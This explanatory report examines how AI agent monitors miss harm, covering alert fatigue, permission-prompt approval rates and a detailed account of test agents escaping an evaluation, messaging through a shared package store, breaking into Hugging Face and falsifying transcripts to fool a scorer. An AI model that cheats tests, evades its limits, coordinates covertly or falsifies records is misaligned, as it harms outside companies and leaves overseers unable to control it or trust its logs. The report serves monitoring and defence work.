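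They warn that the test is too small to rank detectors, and they had used some of the same cases to correct their own. They also leave open whether a detector with finer measurements, such as the timing of a model's answers, could separate real agents from real scripts. Their identity-based detector also missed an agent that both behavioural rules flagged, because the agent reached its model through a service that wasn't in the detector's catalogue.

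These pairs compare an AI agent with an ordinary program, but the same argument applies to comparing an approved agent with an unapproved one. Two laptops may run the same coding agent on the same kind of work, one with the company's approval and one without. A reviewer can tell them apart only by checking a list of who may use what, which is why Canale and Soulis treat authorisation as a matter of identity and policy.

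Knowing the agent's task helps in the same way. The manager's address check and a theft of 2,000 records produce the same hourly count, but a log of the manager's request distinguishes them whatever the alert threshold.

Security teams were dealing with false alarms from harmless activity long before agents. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) quotes an analyst whose customer sells a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale sets off an alarm for a database attack. The analyst cannot switch the rule off because it might also catch a real attack. Another team investigated a large volume of unusual network traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

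*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed what the user intended. A support agent may be allowed to read every customer record, but it has no reason to do so in a session about one refund. A detector that clears an alert because the agent had permission would miss this overreach.

### How many alerts reach people

Techzine reports that Codenotary, which sells agent monitoring, checks more than 3 million agent interactions a day across its customers and flags about 7% of them, or about 210,000. The flags range from exposed passwords to excessive retries, and Codenotary has not published what share pointed to real harm. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, reading them all would take nearly 2,200 people working eight-hour days.

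*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites measurements from a conventional security operations centre, where a company's analysts watch for attacks. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% corresponded to real attacks, or between 2 and 13 a day. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule but had an ordinary business explanation.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners about false positives and then interviewed 21 people in seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and 2 disagreed, while 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming and 4 did not. The 99% in the paper's title is one interviewee's estimate. The researchers concluded that most of the reported false positives were "benign triggers", which are similar to what Microsoft calls benign true positives.

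An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues (2019) found nearly the opposite, that analysts did not see false positives as a significant problem. The disagreement may partly come from how analysts define a false positive. An analyst who counts a benign trigger as a correct alert will report few false positives, even if they spend most of the day dismissing benign triggers. Both findings also depend on who took part. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior managers they could reach, so their numbers apply to those analysts rather than to the profession.

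Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure of 71% for burnout among operations-centre staff. The figure does not separate burnout caused by false alerts from burnout caused by other strains of the job. For example, some centres judge analysts by the number of cases they close, which also rewards quick dismissals.

### Evidence for alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in reviewers' attention and trust when most alerts are false positives. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces it to low alert thresholds, which designers of safety systems choose to miss as few critical events as possible. The resulting false alarms reduce operators' trust, and operators then respond more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry wolf effect.

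People can start to lose trust in alerts after only one false alarm. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers went through three events with warnings that an emergency vehicle was approaching. Drivers whose first two warnings had been true moved over faster at the third than those who had received at least one false alarm. The experiment found no difference between one false alarm and two. Trust may therefore depend less on the exact rate of false alarms than on whether the system has ever been wrong, though the experiment can't show how trust would change after thousands of them.

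Other driving research is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes an experiment in which people ignored the warnings whether or not the system was fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied less when there were more false alarms, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In one, drivers did better with an imperfect system than with a perfect one because they stopped depending on it and noticed the hazards it missed. Similarly, a reviewer who trusts a detector completely may stop looking for anything it hasn't flagged.

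Drivers react within seconds, while an analyst has to weigh evidence. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes an experiment closer to triage. Its 51 participants each judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two distant cities within too short a time to travel between them. For 25 participants, half of the alerts were false. For the other 26, 86% were false, leaving 7 true alerts.

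On average, participants judged 75% of the alerts correctly in the first group and 76% in the second. Accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the fleet's detector, because a participant in the second group who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 86% of the time. The similar averages therefore don't show that false alerts did no harm, and a company that grades its reviewers on accuracy alone would reward them for dismissing alerts unread.

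The participants took a median of 15.6 minutes, which is also too short to reproduce months in the job. In a related thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), Roden suggests, partly from his own work as an analyst, that experience may instead make people comfortable with many false alarms because these teach them what normal activity looks like. That is plausible when alerts differ from one another, but less so for the hundredth identical alert from the same build job.

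Hospitals have longer experience with alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews studies of devices that patients wear on the ward. Of 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Nurses and doctors who received many false or unhelpful alarms sometimes ignored them, including alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some staff switched alarms off. A count of studies does not measure the size of the effect, and the 14 positive results suggest that much depends on the device and how a ward uses it.

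### People who approve an agent's actions

The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from permission prompts, in which an agent asks its user before running a command. Almost all of these requests are harmless, so the user is like a reviewer whose alerts are nearly all false. Unlike anomaly alerts, however, the prompts cover whole classes of action, not just unusual actions picked out by a detector.

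Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Approval could be the right answer nearly every time, so to find out whether people were reading the prompts, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

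Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a drop consistent with alert fatigue. But they missed more than four in five even at the start, so fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or lacked the knowledge to recognise the danger. They were also working in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk. Anthropic compared the testers with an automated check that it sells.

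The content of approval prompts may matter as much as their number. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans probably need correcting more often, but they also describe what the agent is trying to achieve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of trouble with agents and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the request, for example by showing a command but not the files it would change.

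People may stop reading prompts without having come to trust the agent. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviewing the information because of time pressure, fatigue or the amount of it. A company that loosens an agent's permissions after a long run of approvals may be mistaking exhaustion for growing confidence.

Reviewers' behavior also changed over months in records of real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Across ten stages of experience, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

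The agents' code might have improved, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The size of the agents' submissions stayed about the same. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. This fits declining scrutiny better than justified trust, although reviewers with good reason to trust an author may also comment less.

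If false positives do wear reviewers down, lowering the alert threshold can make them miss more incidents. In the first example of 1,000 sessions, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 raised the number of true alerts from 80 to 95 and the number of false ones from 45 to 180. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the true alerts in the shorter queue, and so stop 72 harmful sessions. To stop as many with the longer queue, they have to recognise at least 76% of the true alerts. If they recognise a smaller share than that, they stop fewer harmful sessions than they did at the higher threshold.

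### Reducing the number of alerts

The quickest way to silence a recurring false alert is to add an exclusion to the rule. Dhananjeyan and U studied exclusions over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. After three years, an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force. People have a reason to add an exclusion when false alerts appear, but nobody is responsible for removing it later, which would require finding out what it was for and whether anything now depends on it.

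A rule raises no alert for activity that matches one of its exclusions. Of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, 64.1% would cover any program that used the right name, even one without special privileges. The maintainers also kept exclusions just as long when the rule was the collection's only defence against a technique, as is the case for 84 of the 329 techniques. The study covered public rules and could not count the private exceptions that companies add. For the support agent, an exception that covers one approved mailing and expires the next day would be much safer than a permanent exception for bulk reads.

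Grouping keeps the alerts but presents related ones together. Codex's blocked downloads would become one case instead of a string of alerts, and the reviewer would see the whole sequence, including the harmless destination. Grouping can also reveal an incident when 100 copies of the support agent each leak a record an hour, which doesn't look alarming for any one copy. But grouping too broadly can hide an incident. If the software merges every password alert from the same agent, the alert for a theft can land in a group that already holds 40 alerts from browser automation, and a reviewer who opens only the first alert before closing the group will miss the theft.

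Severity tiers send the most serious alerts to people first. The silent rules in Sophos' telemetry do this by recording activity without interrupting anyone. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend setting tiers by deployment, with closer monitoring for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. This makes sensible use of limited attention, but the operator has to assign the tier before knowing what will happen. The meeting agent may summarise a discussion of a merger, and if it can also send email, a serious leak would be hidden among the low-tier alerts. Reading a small random sample of those alerts would give the operator some idea of what is being missed.

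Better explanations could help reviewers decide faster and for the right reasons. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases built from the centre's own alarms. The analysts were right about whether the alarm was real in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who explained well. The study covers a single centre, but it suggests that analysts can correctly dismiss an alarm for a mistaken reason, and that the same reason may lead them to dismiss a real attack later.

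An explanation supplied with the alert could fix that or make it worse. If an agent writes that it is exporting records for a mailing and the explanation repeats this, the system under suspicion has given the reviewer a reason to dismiss the alert. An explanation that points to a request in the company's records is harder to fake. For permission prompts, showing which files a command will change and whether the user can undo the changes would help.

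A detector can also learn from reviewers' decisions and stop raising alerts like the ones they dismissed. This works only as well as the decisions, and in Moosmann and colleagues' study 17% of them were wrong. If a detector had learned from Anthropic's testers, its training data would have labelled 86% of the dangerous commands as safe. It would then have raised fewer alerts about such commands, giving reviewers fewer chances to correct the mistake.

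Feedback can go to the reviewers instead. Yu and colleagues propose showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later, having a second person check long runs of approvals, and rotating the work. They tested none of these. An operator could also plant harmless test cases among the alerts, much as the vendor did with its dangerous prompts, to measure how many true alerts reviewers recognise.

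The last option is to let a model do the first review. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the human testers, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. They refused only 6 that it had allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

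Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on a model's grading of the harm.

The clearly dangerous commands in the tester study were also easier to judge than many real cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports an independent evaluation of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous cases, where the user's aim was clear but the limits on what the agent was allowed to touch were not. The evaluation found a much higher false negative rate than the 17% Anthropic had published, particularly because some kinds of action never went through the classifier.

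Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with the help of Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that attacked it with artificial cases. The classifier then missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

When one model reviews every agent in a company, its mistakes also repeat across all of them. If it wrongly considers a kind of action harmless, it will miss that kind of action wherever and whenever it occurs. Two tired human reviewers may overlook different things, so the second may notice what the first let through.

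## How do real incidents get missed?

A tired reviewer can dismiss a true alert, but a company can also miss an incident long before anyone has an alert to review. The miss can arise at any of five points:

| Where the miss arises | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Nobody records the activity | An agent runs for 30 seconds on a virtual machine and leaves only network traffic |
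| Scoring | A log exists, but no detector reads it | The company connects its detector to the live support agents and forgets the test copies |
| Threshold | The session scores too low | The support agent issues one ordinary-looking refund to an attacker |
| Comparison | Each agent looks normal, and only the fleet looks odd | 100 copies of the support agent each leak one record an hour |
| Triage | An alert fires and a reviewer dismisses it | A reviewer takes the theft of 2,000 records for a mailing |

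An agent or attacker who knows the baseline may also stay within it on purpose.

A detector's recall covers only the sessions it scored, so it omits harmful sessions that were never recorded or scored. A true alert also counts as a success even if reviewers dismiss it. Suppose a detector scores 75% of a company's harmful sessions and raises an alert on 90% of those, and reviewers act on 80% of the true alerts. The company stops 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 54% of its harmful sessions. A detector with perfect recall would increase that to 60%. Connecting the existing detector to every session would increase it to 72%, provided the extra sessions are no harder to judge.

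### Three warnings before a break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and were looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, with a table of events timed to the minute.

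In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosts so that agents can install what they need. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone had a missing file. OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate, and it had not given many of them internet access. By 26 May some had reached the internet anyway. Around that time the first warning came from people on an internal team, who noticed both the notes and some of the internet access.

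The second warning came on 27 June, when a cybersecurity tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find out which services respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The alert came within about 28 hours of the agents gaining administrator access to Artifactory the previous evening, but they kept that access for another eight days.

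The third followed an outage late on 4 July, when the agents were so active that Artifactory stopped working. An alert fired the next day, and this time responders found the administrator-level compromise. They took the store offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt the store and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached the internet again.

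OpenAI explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But a team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. Without that history, the outage looked like a flaw in one piece of software, so the responders fixed that flaw.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, summarises this as OpenAI seeing models escape in late May and letting the evaluation run. In OpenAI's account, these events happened a month apart. The two failures need different remedies because in May the information did not reach the people who needed it, while in June the people on call knew a good deal and still let the run continue.

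### From the break-in to the discovery

At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Hugging Face server first returned secret data to one of the agents. The intrusion continued until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July OpenAI's cybersecurity tool raised an alert about unusual requests to the systems that manage accounts and permissions. The requests came from agents attacking OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI regards this activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The alert would not have fired if the agents had stopped after leaving Hugging Face.

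Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. On 20 July the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

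The delays below come from the times in OpenAI's table and count the break-in from 04:38 UTC on 11 July.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet, 26 May | Port-sweep alert, 27 June | About a month |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | Break-in, 11 July | About two weeks |
| Outage response, 5 July | Break-in, 11 July | 5 days 9 hours |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Account alert, 19 July | 11 days 12 hours |
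| Break-in, 11 July | Account alert, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 4 days |
| Account alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The detection delay therefore depends on which behaviour counts as the start of the harm. It was just over eight days from the break-in, or about a month from the first internet access in May. The alert that ended the longer delay had no effect.

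The last delay was the shortest, but within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert on 19 July, the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the cybersecurity tool that had raised the alert. An hour later they had full control of one of the underlying machines.

All three alerts fell on a Saturday or Sunday. OpenAI does not name weekend staffing as a cause, and three dates are too few to show that it was.

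OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have" done so. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Both descriptions fit, since staff had three warnings before the break-in and nobody was reading what the agents wrote during it.

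### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI was running security tools on the network and the account systems, but not the monitors best suited to assessing an agent's behaviour.

The most important of these are language models that read an agent's written reasoning along with its actions. Before the incident, OpenAI ran them on many training runs of its most advanced models and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The near-complete coverage it had reported in March applied only to internal coding agents.

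OpenAI had also left out auto-review, a feature of its coding product in which a second model checks any tool call that needs extra permissions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran auto-review on a set of the sessions involved and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

Finally, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that stop its public models from doing dangerous hacking work, to measure what the models could do without them. Running those classifiers silently would not have helped much. OpenAI reports that they would have flagged the agents' ordinary work on ExploitGym as unsafe, so a flag would not have distinguished agents that left the test from those that followed the rules.

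This was mainly a failure to score logs that already existed. The monitors were missing, but OpenAI kept the agents' reasoning and later reviewed millions of sessions from training and testing. The agents often stated openly what they were doing. One reasoned that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope", and another declined to take part because the activity was clearly hacking of real infrastructure.

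Press reports suggest that some staff knew about the gap. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters account based on four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures. They said OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, and staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. Models under evaluation also run on a separate system that OpenAI does not monitor by default.

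Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep releases on time, and the company added no security measures. The employees are unnamed, but the newspaper viewed the messages. If their account is right, OpenAI knew about the monitoring gap and chose to leave it.

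The message board first appeared during training runs in May. OpenAI's reasoning monitors already covered many training runs, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether they covered these. If they did, they either failed to flag weeks of messages between agents or flagged them to no effect. Either outcome would be more informative about the monitors than any later replay.

### Would today's monitor have paged someone in time?

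OpenAI claims that if its current reasoning monitor had been running, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible on timing alone. "More than a day before" means by 04:38 UTC on 10 July, and the agents had regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July. The monitor would have had about 52 hours to detect agents that were describing their own rule-breaking in writing.

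To review the old sessions, OpenAI used what its investigation had found to improve its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour in this incident. It does not say whether the monitor behind the "more than a day" claim includes those improvements. If it does, the result shows that the monitor can recognise an incident OpenAI had adjusted it to recognise.

OpenAI could settle this by replaying the July sessions through the 7 July version of the monitor, or by testing the current monitor on a different kind of incident. The auto-review result is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI built auto-review for customers and does not mention adjusting it for this incident. But OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions it tested or a false positive rate.

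The missing false positive rate affects the main claim too. METR is a research organisation that tests advanced AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents in these experiments in the tens of thousands, of which about 1,200 used the message board. If there were 40,000 agents, 3% of sessions would have involved the board. A mediocre monitor that caught half of those sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 600 true alerts and 388 false ones, a precision of 61%. That is far higher than in the fleet of a million sessions, because harm was much more common here.

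In a week when no agents misbehaved, the same monitor would raise 400 alerts on 40,000 sessions, all of them false. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot clear a severe alert within 30 minutes, so that many false alerts would be disruptive, and the company would be tempted to raise the threshold. Replaying July cannot show whether the monitor would still be sensitive enough after months without misbehavior.

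OpenAI also claims only that the monitor would have paged someone. Responders received two alerts before the break-in and let the tests continue after both. An earlier page would have protected Hugging Face only if the person who received it had stopped the run.

METR's investigation cannot confirm the claim, because checking the claims in OpenAI's report was out of scope and METR did not see that report before publication. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but not OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies.

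METR found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, hoping to fool the test's automated scorer. In some cases the record contained a different command from the one the agent had run. Any monitor that reads such a record scores an action that never happened. All the falsification METR found was small in scale, and OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. But these agents were wrong to believe the scorer was reading their transcripts, and an agent that knew about a real monitor would have a stronger reason to falsify the record.

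Some of the useful information needed no hindsight about the attack. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. With too little capacity to read everything, it could have started with long sessions on tasks that no model had ever solved, though it might not have occurred to anyone to use that rule before July.

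### Small numbers for each agent, large ones for the fleet

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. METR counts more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. About 700 of the 1,200 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

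Each agent wrote an average of about 58 messages over five days, or roughly 12 a day. A detector that scored each agent separately would have had to find something wrong with a dozen small entries in a store the agent was allowed to use. The store as a whole received about 14,000 messages a day. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message, so a fleet-level detector could have had evidence on the first evening.

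Such a detector would have needed to distinguish messages from the traces left by ordinary software installs, which went through the same store. It would also have needed a baseline from before the agents started writing there. OpenAI dates the first stray file to 20 April and the first message to 12 May, so a baseline built in June would have included the misbehaviour.

Agents also varied widely around the average. One acted as an organiser and sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. A detector that monitors agents individually might well have flagged it. The recipients would have been harder to spot, since each was mostly running commands, which was its job in the test.

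The outage on 4 July was a signal from the fleet as a whole, because the agents' combined writes could overload the store without any one agent standing out. But an outage is a poor alarm, because agents had already held administrator access for over a week when it occurred, and a group that wrote a little less would not have caused one.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face discovered the break-in first, although it had only the traces the agents left on its systems. It could not read their reasoning and did not know whose agents they were.

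Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an anomaly detector detected an attack. The detector uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise, and it flagged the attack because several signals fitted together, though none revealed it alone.

The disclosure omits the time of the first alert, so the exact detection delay is unclear. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face therefore took at most 2 days and 10 hours from the first loss of secret data to detect the attack and respond. OpenAI's detection delay, measured from the same starting point, was more than three times that.

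Even so, 2 days and 10 hours was a long time, because OpenAI found that these agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one worker machine to controlling several of Hugging Face's clusters. The attack began on a Saturday and spread over the weekend. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the detector had flagged something before anyone looked at its alerts, although Hugging Face does not say so.

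A detector reading only Hugging Face's logs could not have scored the earliest actions in the attack, because the agents first worked their way through other companies' systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes from Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters. The timeline begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before the agents obtained secret data from any Hugging Face server. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs on a sandbox that the agents had used, then matched them with its own logs.

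Safety filters delayed the investigation. Hugging Face first sent the attack logs to commercial AI models, which blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to a model it could run on its own machines and did in hours what it says would usually take days.

### Two hours at Meta

In Srikumar and Nguyen's example from Meta, data was exposed for two hours. After the Hugging Face break-in began, OpenAI took about 100 times as long to detect that its agents had broken out.

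Two hours can still be too slow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 163 recorded actions an hour over four and a half days, which is more than 300 actions in two hours. noze notes that they did most of the work in a single day, when the pace was much higher. When data is exposed, all the damage can also happen in the first few minutes if someone copies it.

The delay alone isn't enough to tell what kind of miss occurred. A two-hour delay could mean that a detector raised an alert immediately but nobody reviewed it for two hours, or that no detector was running and an employee happened to notice the problem. Incident reports would be more useful to others if companies gave the times of both the first alert and the first response, as OpenAI did for 19 July.

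### Which misses would a better detector have fixed?

A better detector would have changed little about OpenAI's three early warnings. In late May, people had already noticed the behaviour. On 27 June, the alert was correct and reasonably quick, and responders correctly identified what the agents were doing. On 5 July, responders found a serious compromise and repaired it. Each case needed somebody to recognise that agents were defeating the limits on their own test, tell the people in charge, and have the authority to stop it. A detector could have helped slightly by attaching the earlier findings to each new alert, so that the responders on 5 July would have known about the message board.

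The main fault during the break-in was that no monitor was connected to the evaluations. The agents described what they were doing so openly that even a mediocre monitor would probably have flagged some of them. OpenAI already had much better ones, and connecting one to the evaluations would have helped far more than improving it.

Better detection would have helped most with signals that were weak for one agent but strong for the group. A detector that scored agents one at a time could have had excellent recall on ordinary misbehaviour and still failed to flag most of the 1,200 agents, unless it read their reasoning. OpenAI could have built a different detector that counted activity across the shared store, which would not have needed access to the agents' reasoning.

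Better scoring is also the direct remedy when a harmful session scores just below the threshold. The break-in doesn't show how often OpenAI's reasoning monitors would miss a session this way, because none of them was scoring the sessions.

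## How are detectors tested, and what do the results show?

To measure how often a monitor misses harmful sessions, a tester needs sessions already known to be harmful, and most operators have very few. They could search for more among the sessions that raised no alert. In the fleet of a million sessions a day, the detector misses one harmful session a day among the 999,000 it does not flag. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have a 1% chance of finding it and, at 12 sessions an hour, would need 104 working days.

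Faults that a detector misses may go unreported, because an agent can do something wrong and still finish its task. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,264 trajectories from the OpenClaw agent running on six models. Almost all the runs passed the benchmark's automatic check of the result, but 9.3% of the runs that passed contained a fault, such as ignoring an error or writing to an outside system too early. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) gave groups of agents escape-room puzzles. Depending on the model, 7.7% to 30.4% of the faulty actions happened in puzzles that the agents still solved.

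Labels can be wrong too. The OpenClaw trajectories were labelled automatically. Two people also checked 300 of them, and the automatic labels matched the final human verdict on 280. If 6.7% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect detector will appear to be wrong on 6.7% of sessions, and the test can't be used to distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

### Why good papers rarely led to working products

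In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why security teams rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning. Researchers had published many such detectors with good results, and machine learning already worked well in spam filters and product recommendations.

Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things it has never seen. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal behaviour. It therefore works only if those examples cover everything normal. The "closed world" in the title refers to this assumption, which fails for network traffic because traffic varies so much, even within one network.

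Errors also have worse consequences in security. A shopper can ignore a bad book recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and one missed attack can do serious damage. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between the detector's report that some activity is unusual and the operator's need to know what the activity means and whether the site allows it.

Finally, they argued that sound tests were very hard to run. Companies rarely share real traffic because it is private, and the best-known public test data was by then a decade old. They did not rule out machine learning for the job, but advised researchers to target a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and to work out why a detector succeeds as well as why it fails.

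### The DARPA tests

That public data came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which compared intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work. Real traffic was too sensitive to release, so the laboratory generated the background traffic and the attacks for an imaginary Air Force base. In *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, Haines, Rossey and Lippmann describe the result as "realistic background traffic and many examples of realistic attacks".

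In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that the laboratory had published no evidence that its background traffic would set off false alarms as often as real traffic does. Real networks carry a lot of odd but harmless data. For example, badly written software can send floods of packets that look just like an attack. McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included such floods.

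The traffic volume also looked too low. On four days that McHugh sampled, traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits a second, for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500 kilobits a second. The laboratory reported false alarms per day, which increase with traffic, so McHugh estimated that a busier network might see 10 to 100 times as many.

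The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. Of about 310 attacks, 64 were probes, in which someone looks for weaknesses without breaking in, and 114 were attempts by an ordinary user to take full control of a machine. In practice, probes were by far the most common attack. A detector that caught every probe and nothing else would have caught about 21% of the attacks in this test, but most of those on a real network.

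The training data also showed that only a few of the base's machines came under serious attack. McHugh pointed out that a team could easily have reduced its false alarms by ignoring the others, but he did not accuse any team of doing so.

### Which of these criticisms apply to agents?

Realism is still a weakness. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security and rates them on four measures of quality. The papers averaged 4.1 out of 5 for how clearly they described the threat but only 2.9 for real-world applicability, the lowest of the four. The reviewers also warn that researchers are more likely to publish successes, so reported results may overstate how well detection works.

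About 66% of the papers dealt with attacks on what an agent reads, such as prompt injections, while 4.7% dealt with attacks on what it does, such as misusing a tool or escaping from a sandbox. A test built from these papers would contain few cases like the Hugging Face break-in.

Normal behaviour also varies as much as Sommer and Paxson would have expected, because each model makes its own kinds of mistake. When an agent in the escape rooms had to pick out a clue among distractions, DeepSeek-R1 failed 54% of the time and the other four models less than 3%. In planning, DeepSeek-R1 never failed and GPT-5.4 failed 34% of the time. A detector tested on one model could have to catch a very different mix of faults after an upgrade.

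Ma and colleagues tried 25 detection methods on these sessions. The methods relied heavily on labelled examples of faults. The performance gap between learning with and without labels was about 1.5 times as large as in earlier tests on ordinary tables of data, which supports Sommer and Paxson's doubts about learning from normal behaviour alone. Results also varied with the model the agents used. Faults that started a chain of later errors, which an operator would most like to catch, were among the hardest to detect.

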